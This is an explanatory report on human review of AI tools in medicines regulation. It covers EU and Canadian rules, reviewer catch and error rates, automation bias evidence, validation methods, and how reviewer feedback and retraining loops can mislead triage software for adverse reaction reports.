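The Biotech Act is still a proposal, which the Commission adopted in December 2025. Parliament and the Council were negotiating it in June 2026. Article 31 would require EMA, in cooperation with the Commission, to develop guidance on AI throughout a medicine's life cycle. Other articles concern AI in clinical trials, environments for testing AI, and better data.

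As the Commission presented it to regulators, the proposal would require EMA to write guidance but wouldn't itself specify when an agency must have a person review an output. The guidance is to cover authorisation procedures as well as companies' work, so it could eventually affect how agencies use AI in their own assessments. EMA has confirmed that its questions and answers on pharmacovigilance will contribute to the guidance.

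### An agency tool that closes reports without review

Suppose a national agency in the EU uses a classifier to grade adverse reaction reports. Staff read the reports marked "serious" and the software closes the rest, so the system is fully automatic for the reports it closes.

The GDPR applies to the personal data in the reports, but Article 22 probably doesn't prevent the tool from closing them. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The tool acts alone, but closing a report usually has no legal effect on the patient and doesn't decide their treatment. A patient is arguably significantly affected if the agency would otherwise have warned their doctor, and that argument would be stronger if the agency routinely gave such warnings.

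The AI Act doesn't appear to classify the tool as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't require a reviewer even after December 2027. The agency still has to make sure the staff who run the tool understand it.

The EMA and FDA principles support a risk-based approach. Closing reports unread is difficult to reconcile with that approach if the agency hasn't measured how many serious reports the software misses. But the principles are advice, the reflection paper is for companies, and Annex 22 is for manufacturing.

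Canada's directive could apply only if Health Canada used the tool. It covers administrative decisions about people or businesses, and closing a report may not count as one. If it does, the department would have to consider that a missed case of liver failure could lead to irreversible harm in other patients. A rating of level III or IV would mean the software couldn't close reports by itself.

An older rule may restrict the EU agency more than any of these texts. EU pharmacovigilance law requires national agencies and companies to send reports of serious suspected reactions to the EU database within 15 days, and reports of non-serious ones within 90 days. The law doesn't require a person to read each report, but if an agency's software marks a serious report as non-serious, the agency can miss the 15-day deadline.

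The best model in the Swedish triage study missed about a third of the serious reports. If the agency used a model like this, it might comply with every AI rule described here and still close hundreds of reports that someone should have read.

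## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

A reviewer can correct a wrong output, but can also replace a correct one with a mistake. The error rate after review depends on both:

Error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Here e is the probability that the machine is wrong, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. In an invented example, c is 60% and w is 1%. For 10,000 outputs, this gives:

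| Machine's error rate | Machine's errors | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 490 (4.9%) |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 95 | 295 (about 3%) |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 (about 1.4%) |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 100 | 104 (about 1%) |

Review reduces the number of errors only if e > w ÷ (c + w), which is about 1.6% here. A reviewer who reduces errors in a weak model's output can therefore add errors to a strong model's output while working just as carefully. When an agency upgrades its software, it has to check whether review still helps.

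The error rate after review is h in the formula for the review threshold. With these values of c and w, the 3% threshold from the earlier example rises to 4.9%.

A reviewer can increase the number of errors and still reduce the harm they do. Suppose the machine has marked 10,000 reports "not serious" and is wrong about 100 of them. The reviewer catches 60 of the serious reports but sends 99 minor ones to the urgent queue, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 139. If each missed report leads to 500 minutes of extra work and each false alarm to 20, the corrections save 30,000 minutes and the new errors add about 2,000. (The reviews themselves take 100,000 minutes, at 10 minutes each.) An agency therefore needs separate figures for c and w.

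### Evidence from experiments

CIOMS wrote in 2025 that experience of testing people and AI as a team in pharmacovigilance was limited. EMA, the FDA and the Swedish agency don't seem to have published figures for c or w. The closest evidence is the expert review of predictions for 17 difficult chemicals, which are too few to give a reliable rate.

Most of the experiments below come from clinical medicine, not medicines regulation. Drug safety assessors mainly read text and may have more time per case than a radiologist, so they could catch more or fewer errors than the reviewers in these experiments.

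#### People, AI and the two combined

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The meta-analysis reports the difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. A positive value means the combination did better.

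| Combination compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| People alone, where they were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where it was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but the two together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one of the experiments, the same kind of AI system was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about 55% of the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, and about 81% of the birds alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

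The formula predicts this pattern, but the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. Results varied greatly between experiments, and participants ranged from doctors to people doing small paid tasks online. The experiments also predate most current language models. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average result was slightly positive but could be due to chance.

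#### Doctors with language models

A trial published in 2024 randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI. The doctors using GPT-4 mostly didn't benefit from having access to better answers than their own.

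Later results are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials. In one, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care, though the doctors took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnoses. Doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either trial.

A dermatology experiment gives enough detail to estimate c and w. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites medical sources. They judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

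The published counts imply the following breakdown:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 44 |
| **Total** | | **736** | **128** |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, an error rate of 12.5%. The physicians' final error rate was 17.4%. If we treat the physicians as reviewers of CORA's answers, they caught 31 of its 92 errors (c = 34%) and gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions that CORA got right (w = 10%). Reviewers like these would reduce errors only if the software were wrong more than about 24% of the time.

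The physicians rejected correct advice more often than they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one (61 cases versus 17). An agency that worries only about excessive trust could overlook this more common problem. However, the questions came from public tests that may have been in the model's training data, so CORA's advantage could be smaller on real cases.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, for example by confirming the wrong code for a reaction. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

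#### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

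| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group accepted more than half of the machine's wrong suggestions. Since every reader saw a suggestion for every mammogram, the experiment doesn't show how often readers would have been wrong without one. In the second set, 30% of the suggestions were also wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a real system.

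A separate eye-tracking study tested errors of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The radiologists also made fewer and shorter fixations on these images. An assessor might likewise skim a report because the software has marked it "not serious".

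#### A smaller effect in lung pathology

Automation bias isn't always this strong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of these, the pathologist adopted a wrong answer under the study's strict definition.

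That is 10% of the wrong predictions, a much better result than the radiologists'. But it doesn't measure c, because the pathologists may have been wrong without AI in some of the other 108. The model's developers also ran the trial. Several pathologists presumably read the same cases, so the 120 observations may come from fewer distinct AI mistakes.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that professionals can lose skill by relying on software comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In a study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards.

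This was a before-and-after study, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. Sánchez treats it as a signal for further research. AI clearly helps while it is running. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

If drug safety assessors were affected in the same way, c would gradually fall. In the invented example, a decline of a fifth would reduce c from 60% to 48%, and the error rate after review of a 5% model would rise from about 3% to 3.5%. An agency could miss this decline if it measured assessors' performance only when they were using the software. If assessors regularly handle some cases without AI, the agency can compare their results on those cases over several years.

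### Why reviewers miss errors

CIOMS warns of the "low prevalence effect", in which people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from AI, makes a similar point about accurate models, whose users have learned to expect correct answers. A reviewer who checks 100 outputs a day from a model with a 1% error rate sees about one error a day. At 0.1%, they see about one every ten working days. A better model can therefore lower the catch rate c as well as the error rate e. If c falls from 60% to 40% when e falls from 5% to 1%, about 1.6% of outputs are wrong after review, compared with 1% without review.

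*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models explain their answers fluently, which makes the answers more credible whether or not they are true. Citations can have the same effect. In 48 decisions in the dermatology experiment, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

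That comparison wasn't randomized, and physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more willing to see support in a source. But the citations also helped when the physician was wrong and CORA was right, as apparent support raised the share who accepted CORA's answer from 34% to 77%.

**Checking takes time and attention.** In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey traced complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring the machine. People defer to the machine more when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. This is worrying for causality judgements, where a proper check takes as long as the original assessment.

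When the machine has already labelled a reaction "not serious", the reviewer may look for reasons to agree instead of asking how serious it was. A wrong answer can lead directly to harm. In a study cited by *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted wrong automated diagnoses of an irregular heart rhythm in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### What might help

Making reviewers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act will require for high-risk systems, is probably not enough. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had trained in using AI.

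#### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer can record an answer before seeing the software's. This guarantees at least one judgement that the machine didn't influence. It also lets the agency count how often reviewers then change a right answer to a wrong one, or a wrong one to a right one.

There is weaker evidence that reviewers make better final decisions when they answer before seeing the AI's answer. Physicians in the dermatology experiment all answered first, but when CORA was wrong they abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers. The experiment had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first reduced such errors. Everett and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. *AI Consilium* reports that both arrangements improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, so the trial doesn't clearly support one order over the other.

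Judging first also removes much of the time saving, because the reviewer has to do the whole assessment. An agency could require it for cases where errors have very serious consequences and for a random sample of the rest.

#### Planted errors

An agency can insert outputs it knows to be wrong into reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch. This gives a direct estimate of c and may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare.

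Support for the second effect comes from laboratory research on visual search, not document review. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that people missed many more targets when targets were rare. Short practice periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets once they became rare again. The practice made people readier to report a target, not better at telling targets from non-targets, so it could also raise w. An agency that plants errors should check whether reviewers start changing more correct outputs.

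To estimate a c of about 60% to within ten percentage points, an agency needs roughly 92 errors. At a natural error rate of 1%, that means 9,200 outputs for which someone knows the right answer. If a team reviews 200 outputs a day and two of them contain planted errors, it reaches 92 in 46 working days. The planted errors double the error rate that the team sees, so the estimate of c may be a little too high. Planting 20 errors a day would produce an estimate in a week, but conditions would be so unusual that the agency might learn little about normal work.

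Someone has to remove the planted outputs before they affect a real report. Planted outputs also test only for errors the agency has thought of. Reviewers might catch 90% of planted dosing errors and still miss the first reports of a new kind of liver damage.

#### Limits on workload

Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor a machine less well when other tasks compete for their attention, which indirectly supports limiting reviewers' workloads. Their findings don't show how many reports a drug safety assessor can check in a day. An agency could find out by comparing how many planted errors its staff catch at different workloads.

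Reviewing fewer reports can sometimes catch more errors. In an invented example, suppose an assessor can either check 50 reports carefully and catch 80% of their errors, or check 100 quickly and catch half. If the 50 most doubtful reports have an 8% error rate and the other 50 have a 2% rate, the first group contains four errors and the second contains one. Checking only the first group carefully would catch 3.2 errors on average, compared with 2.5 from checking both groups quickly. This works only if the software's scores identify the doubtful reports.

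#### Displayed uncertainty

Showing reviewers how confident the machine is might help them decide when to trust it. RSNA, the radiological society, reports that Dratsch suggested this after his experiment, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment didn't test any of these suggestions.

The pooled evidence is discouraging. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither displayed confidence nor explanations made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

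Well-calibrated confidence scores could still help reviewers in some systems, even if they don't help on average across many. But people often reason poorly with probabilities, and a high score on a wrong output can make their decisions worse. An agency may benefit more from using the scores to choose which cases a person reviews than from showing them to that person.

### Validating the person and the machine together

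Separate tests of the software and the reviewer can't predict how well they will work together. An early example is computer-aided detection for mammography, which US public health insurers gave financial incentives to use in the early 2000s. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, cite a study which found that doctors did no better with it, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with the software. They argue that regulators should evaluate the whole system, including the staff, training and workflow, though they accept that regulators can't yet do this fully.

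#### The CIOMS approach

Section 5.4 of the CIOMS report applies the same idea to pharmacovigilance. If AI supports a human decision, the test should measure how well the two perform together. It has to allow for differences in skill and preference between reviewers, and participants should have the same qualifications as the system's intended users. CIOMS also recommends asking whether reviewers can readily spot the software's errors and whether the whole process does better than a fully manual one.

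For an agency's triage software, the test could work like this:

1. Independent assessors agree on the right answer for a set of reports without seeing the software's output.
2. The agency randomly assigns which reports each reviewer grades alone and which with the software, under normal time limits.
3. It compares the reviewers alone, the software alone and the combination, and calculates c and w for each reviewer.
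4. It sets a minimum sensitivity in advance as well as a limit on false alarms.

The comparison should include the software alone, even if the agency intends to keep a reviewer for accountability. Otherwise the agency can't tell whether the reviewer prevents errors or adds them. Differences between reviewers matter too. If one catches 80% of the errors and another 40%, the average of 60% describes neither, and patients' safety depends on which of them gets the report.

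Some tasks are harder to test. CIOMS notes that experts in signal detection already know about past safety signals, so they can't rediscover them without prior knowledge. And if the combination of reviewer and machine is supposed to outperform experts, the experts' answers can't serve as the standard. An agency could use newer cases whose outcome became clear only after the test, but it might have to wait years for enough of them.

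#### The VITAL framework

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a validation method for AI agents in drug development. An agent is software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, such as searching databases, running an analysis and writing a report. Most of the team work for the drug company AstraZeneca, the research company IQVIA or the chip maker NVIDIA, so they have an interest in regulators accepting such systems.

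The company first gives the system a risk score, which determines how much testing it needs:

Risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

The score is calculated by multiplying autonomy, rated from 1 to 10, by three other factors, which start at 1 and rise if an action is hard to undo, the system is hard to understand or patients could be harmed. A system that ranks hospitals as possible trial sites gets 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9, or "moderate". The company can't reduce this score by adding a reviewer. It has to treat review as a safety control and show that the control works. But systems that only advise a person already score lower on autonomy, so the human decision lowers the score before anyone has tested it.

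The team chose the numbers for illustration. When they used a narrower range of multipliers, three of their four example systems moved to a lower risk category.

The more useful part for an agency is Burugupalli and colleagues' test of the reviewer's position, under which oversight is effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. Someone who sees only a finished recommendation may reject an implausible one but can't notice that the agent skipped a database three steps earlier. A reviewer who approves the plan at the start may have little control over what the agent does next. The company should therefore introduce failures at different steps and check whether the reviewer can see and stop them.

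In a drug safety system, one such test could involve removing a report of liver failure from the files that an agent summarises. A reviewer who sees the list of files and can open the database has a chance of noticing that the report is missing. If the reviewer sees only the summary, failing to notice is due to the system's design rather than carelessness.

VITAL also recommends recording when reviewers edit, reject or override an output. These records show how often reviewers disagree with the software but not which was right, so they can't replace a test with known answers. The framework still needs testing, and its developers plan a 12-to-18-month study of three to five systems. Among other things, the study will measure whether different validators give the same system the same risk level.

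#### After an update

An agency should repeat the test when the software changes, even if the new version is more accurate. Gerke and colleagues discuss a hypothetical hospital alarm that is updated to warn of a patient's deterioration 15 minutes earlier, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Staff might start to ignore the updated alarm because nothing seems wrong with the patient when it sounds.

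The same could happen with triage software updated to detect serious reactions from subtler evidence. Its new alarms may be correct but look wrong to a reviewer, who then overrules them. Tests of the software alone would show higher sensitivity, even though fewer serious reports might reach the urgent queue. The agency can check for this by giving reviewers the cases on which the old and new versions differ and comparing their decisions with independently established answers.

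## How reviewers' decisions change the algorithm

A reviewer who corrects the software's answer fixes one case. An agency can also use the correction to improve the next version of the software and to decide how many cases people still need to review. Both uses can go wrong, because reviewers see only some of the cases and sometimes accept the software's mistakes.

### From one correction to a new version

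Suppose a patient writes that their eyes turned yellow while they were taking the diabetes tablet and that the hospital kept them overnight. A classifier gives the report a 12% chance of being serious. With the costs used earlier, reports with a chance between 3% and 25% go to a reviewer, who marks this one "serious".

When a reviewer changes a label, the agency should record the new label, the software's version and score, what the reviewer saw before deciding, and the reason for the change. A reason such as "hospital stay described in everyday words" helps developers identify wording that the model misses. But if the reviewer learned about the hospital stay only by phoning the patient, that information was not in the text the model processed. Training the model on that text with the label "serious" would teach it to label harmless wording as serious.

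A second reviewer may object that a night in the emergency department isn't a hospital stay. A vote would settle the dispute for this report, but not for the next one. CIOMS recommends a written labelling guideline and suggests having several people label at least some of the same cases. The agency may also have to leave out old labels that followed outdated rules. Writing the guideline can be useful in itself, because staff have to agree on decisions they had each been making in their own way.

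Inconsistent labels limit how much retraining can improve an algorithm. *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* (Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues, 2025) describes software trained on Canadian emergency department records that staff had coded by hand. Some coders had recorded injuries at the entrance of a building as indoors, and others as outdoors. Extending the training data from two years to seven, or from about 317,000 cases to 976,000, made little difference. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 79.1% for the direct cause of the injury, which has 861 possible codes, but fell from 88.9% to 87.4% for the location.

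Once the reviewers agree on a label, the developers add it to the training data. One report among the roughly 15,000 that the Swedish agency used would barely change the model, so developers usually collect many corrections before retraining it. Retraining adjusts the model's parameters instead of adding a rule about a symptom such as yellow eyes, so it can also change the model's answers to unrelated reports.

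The new version therefore needs to be tested on reports that were not used to develop it. A corrected report can go into the training data or the test data, but not both. If a doctor and a patient both reported the same reaction, the two reports should go into the same set. CIOMS also warns that if the training and test data cover the same few medicines, the results will overstate how well the model works on the many others the agency then uses it for. Developers should finish making their choices about the model before they open the test data, or they may keep adjusting the model until it fits that data.

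The agency can run both versions on the same reports and compare the results. Suppose the new version finds 40 serious reports that the old one missed, but misses 15 that the old one found. Sensitivity has gone up, but if most of the 15 concern newborn babies, the agency shouldn't release the new version. The agency also has to measure precision again, because the new version flags different reports and someone has to check whether they are serious.

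Just before release, the developers can run a fixed set of reports with known answers through the new version to catch obvious faults. Keeping the old version is sensible in case they need to go back to it. CIOMS also wants staff who report a problem to hear what happened to it. Reviewers who never hear back may stop writing down their reasons.

### Active learning

Labelling takes up experts' time, so developers may choose which cases to give them instead of waiting for corrections. This is called active learning. The developers train a model on a small set of labelled cases, let it score the unlabelled ones, and send experts the cases it is least sure of. They retrain the model with the new labels and repeat the process until the model is accurate enough.

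With two categories, the least certain cases are those scored near 50%. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, also describes "query by committee", in which several models score each case and experts label the cases whose scores differ most between models.

*BioSift*, a paper on sorting biomedical abstracts, cites a system that reached 82% accuracy after training on only 2% of the examples used to train a similar model in the ordinary way.

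Active learning and the review threshold select different cases. In the earlier example, a report with a 50% chance of being serious goes straight into the urgent queue. Active learning would send it to an expert, since its label is likely to improve the model. An agency that wants safer decisions now and a better model later has to set aside time for both kinds of review.

Active learning can also miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. As *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* points out, the method relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. If a model gives a 99% probability that "yellow eyes" is harmless, active learning won't select that report. The BERT models in the Swedish triage study gave extreme scores, so active learning would have missed some of their errors.

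In *Integrated Random Negative Sampling and Uncertainty Sampling in Active Learning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) combined cases the algorithm was uncertain about with randomly drawn negative examples and reported better retrieval of articles on drug interactions.

The experts' answers may be wrong too. *A drop-out mechanism for active learning based on one-attribute heuristics* criticises studies that assume unbiased labellers, and cites an experiment in which using human labellers increased a model's errors on new cases by up to fortyfold. That result is extreme, but active learning selects borderline cases, on which experts are probably most likely to disagree. Getting two independent labels for these cases may be worth the extra work.

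### Corrections to language models

An agency that uses a large language model often can't retrain it, or doesn't want to. The FDA says that Elsa "does not train on input data" or on anything companies submit, which protects trade secrets and patients' data. It also means that correcting a summary doesn't change the model, so it can make the same mistake for another employee.

The developers can still use corrections to change what surrounds the model. Suppose a model that extracts data from adverse reaction reports keeps entering the date of the letter as the date of the reaction:

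| What the developers change | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (the prompt) | "Don't use the date of the letter as the date of the reaction" | The model may leave the field empty when both happened on the same day |
| Examples in the prompt | A report with two dates and the correct answer | The model may copy details from the example |
| Documents it retrieves | A corrected guide to the date fields | The search may still find the old guide |
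| Test set | The misread report, with the correct date | The test loses value if developers keep adjusting the prompt to pass it |

Only the first three can correct the error. The fourth lets the agency notice if it returns after an update.

Developers have long improved simpler software without retraining. *Development of a text mining algorithm for identifying adverse drug reactions* describes a program that searches patient records for possible reactions. The team added words and phrases that suggest a reaction or rule one out, to fix problems found in an earlier study. In another project, cited in *An industry perspective on the use of machine learning*, software showed experts candidate cases from medical records and helped turn their judgements into rules. Measured against clinical review, the resulting case definition had a sensitivity of 92% and a precision of 79%.

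Reviewers' corrections can change the algorithm only if someone collects them. The FDA says its developers have worked with reviewers on new uses for Elsa, so the developers probably get some feedback. The announcement of version 4.0 doesn't describe a routine way to record staff corrections. An agency could add a button that saves the original answer, the corrected one and the reason for the change, and assign someone to read these records every week.

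### A search system that learned from its users

Companies that make cell and gene therapies, which use living cells or genetic material as treatment, must follow rules that differ between countries and change often. *Search, identification, and curation of cell and gene therapy product regulations* (Schaut, Shrivastav and colleagues, 2023) describes how the drug company Janssen built software to find these rules. The paper shows in unusual detail how a system learns from its reviewers, although this software doesn't assess medicines.

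The company began with a manual search, in which three or four experts needed about 20 hours per country and found 167 relevant regulations in 27 countries. These regulations became the software's first examples. In a three-month pilot, the software searched a regulatory database every day while the experts continued their manual searches, so that the team could check whether the software missed anything. The software also found regulations that the manual searches had missed because their wording didn't match the search terms.

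The software showed experts each document with a recommendation and a confidence score. In training, the system gave more weight to decisions that experts agreed with and penalised those they disagreed with. Experts also marked words or short phrases that made a document relevant or irrelevant, so the model did not have to learn from hundreds of pages at once.

| | Pilot | After nine more months of training |
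|---|---|---|
| Documents screened per day | 1,500 | 9,000 |
| Documents shown to experts | 100 | 400 |
| Regulations added to the collection | 1–2 | about 10 |

Many early results were irrelevant. At the start of the nine-month pilot, reviewing one month of search results took about 12 days, but eventually the experts could review two months of results in a day. The algorithm's learning doesn't explain all of this improvement, because during the pilot the developers also programmed fixed filters to remove irrelevant documents that kept coming back.

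#### How good the final system was

Schaut and colleagues report that the software recognised 87% of the relevant regulations and 84% of the irrelevant ones. They give its precision as 85%, but that figure only fits a test with about as many relevant documents as irrelevant ones. The team balanced its training data this way, but only about 5% of the documents in the stream the software was designed for were relevant. Out of 1,000 such documents, the software would correctly recommend about 44 of the 50 relevant ones and wrongly recommend 152 of the other 950, which gives a precision of about 22%.

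The missed 13% matter more to a company that has to obey every rule. To reduce that risk, the software also shows experts documents with low scores.

The test's independence is unclear because the team used users' decisions both to train the model and to evaluate it. When a user accepted a wrong recommendation, the error raised the model's measured performance and became part of its training data. The team also compared the results with manual searches every day for seven months. This is a better check, but the pilot had shown that manual searches miss regulations too. All the paper's authors worked for the company.

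Two experts have to agree before the system adds a regulation to the collection or deletes one, so one expert's careless click can't distort what the system learns. This safeguard is easy to copy, but it protects less against errors that both experts accept because they saw the same recommendation.

### How feedback can mislead

#### Only reviewed cases get labels

Suppose an agency's software processes 10,000 adverse reaction reports a month, sending 1,000 to reviewers and automatically clearing the other 9,000 as not serious. If 1% of the cleared reports are actually serious, reviewers never see those 90 reports.

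A model retrained only on the reviewers' decisions gets no information about these 90 reports. If many of them describe jaundice as "yellow eyes", the next version will probably clear such reports too. The new version may still do better on the kind of report that reviewers see, in which case the agency's records would show steady progress.

A blind audit can reveal the problem. Auditing 300 randomly chosen cleared reports should turn up about three errors and takes 50 hours at 10 minutes per report.

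One audit gives only a rough estimate. There is a 5% chance that it finds no errors. If it finds three, the true error rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%, or about 19 to 260 errors among the 9,000 reports. If a year of monthly audits finds 36 errors in 3,600 reports, the range narrows to between 0.7% and 1.4%, provided the software and the reports haven't changed much.

The auditor shouldn't know which reports the software cleared, because knowing this would suggest that they are minor. The agency can mix the 300 reports with some from the reviewers' queue and hide the scores for all of them.

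The audited reports are also useful for retraining. Each one stands for 30 cleared reports (9,000 ÷ 300), so the developers can give it 30 times the weight of a report from the reviewers' queue. Without this weighting, doubtful reports would be heavily overrepresented in the training data. The weighting also multiplies the effect of a wrong label on an audited report, so a second person should check those with surprising results.

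#### Reviewers confirm the model's errors

Automation bias affects training as well as individual decisions. Suppose the software is wrong about 100 of 1,000 reviewed reports, and the reviewers catch 60 of the errors and add none of their own. The other 40 errors enter the training data as confirmed answers. If the agency then measures the model against the reviewers' decisions, it will find an error rate of 6% instead of the true 10%.

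CIOMS warns of a "vicious circle" if developers include AI-generated information in the reference standard for later models without knowing where it came from. The agency should therefore record, for each label, whether the reviewer saw the software's suggestion first. It should use only labels made without seeing the suggestion as test data. It can still train on the others, but may want to give them less weight, especially where the reviewer agreed with the software within seconds.

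#### The model changes its future data

A model can also influence what happens to people, and therefore the data collected later. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using records of about 31,000 intensive care stays. The model predicts which patients will die. If a doctor trusts a wrong prediction of death and gives painkillers instead of treatment, the patient may die, and the record then seems to confirm the prediction.

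About 10% of the patients in the data died, so out of 1,000 patients, 100 would die and 900 would survive. If the model wrongly predicts death for 20% of the survivors, as in one of the experiments, and doctors always follow it, the simulation records another 180 deaths. The next version learns from 280 deaths instead of 100 and predicts death more often.

With full trust, the false alarm rate rose with each update. The AUC, a common overall measure of how well a model ranks patients who die above those who survive, stayed stable in one of the tests because the ranking hardly changed. But the model predicted death for more and more patients, so an agency that tracked only the AUC would have missed the rise in false alarms.

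The simulation also tested several ways of limiting the damage:

- **Not updating the model.** A model trained on the earliest data and never updated did worse than one updated with correct labels, but better than one updated with labels that the model had influenced.
- **Keeping the old data.** False alarms rose fastest when each update used only the newest cases, and more slowly when it also included the original training data.
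- **Trusting the model less.** False alarms rose more slowly when doctors followed the model only some of the time.
- **Leaving out suspect cases.** The best method excluded every new case for which the model had predicted death. It came close to removing exactly the wrong labels.

Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and no real doctors took part. Later research includes a 2022 paper by the same team on how errors grow when developers update a model already in use, and *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024).

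In drug safety, follow-up could cause a milder version of this problem. If staff phone the senders of reports marked "serious", those reports gain details about hospital stays and test results, while reports marked "not serious" stay short. A model trained on the finished files might then learn to label short reports "not serious". The agency could reduce this effect by training the model only on the original text of each report, and by following up a random sample of the reports marked "not serious".

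### Reducing and restoring review

The same records can help an agency decide how much people need to review. CIOMS wants organisations to base any reduction in review on indicators chosen in advance and on experts' checks of sample outputs. It leaves the figures to each organisation. For software that grades adverse reaction reports, the steps might be:

| Step | What people check | Evidence needed to begin |
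|---|---|---|
| Background trial | Every report, without seeing the software's answer | Good results on old reports |
| Assisted review | Every report, with the answer visible | High enough sensitivity in the trial, including for new medicines and newborn babies |
| Partial automation | Doubtful reports, certain dangerous categories and a blind audit | An error rate below the review threshold in every group the software will clear |
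| Lighter review | Fewer doubtful reports, with the same blind audit | Several good audits in a row, with no major change in the software or the reports |

Independent judgements, like those in the background trial, are better evidence for these steps than high agreement during assisted review. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 100 checks that find no errors in a group are just enough to support an error rate below the 3% threshold. The blind audit shouldn't shrink with the rest of the review, because it becomes the agency's only source of information about most of its reports.

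#### An example from injury statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has gone through a similar process in coding written descriptions of workplace injuries. It trains a model on cases that staff have coded, and assigns the model's code automatically only if the model's confidence exceeds a set threshold. According to the bureau's slides, the software was at first used only for review, and its use expanded gradually.

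The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives the shares for its injury survey:

| Code | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 26% | 75% | 86% | 90% | 65% |
| Type of injury | 0% | 70% | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| Event that caused it | 0% | 14% | 59% | 73% | 66% |

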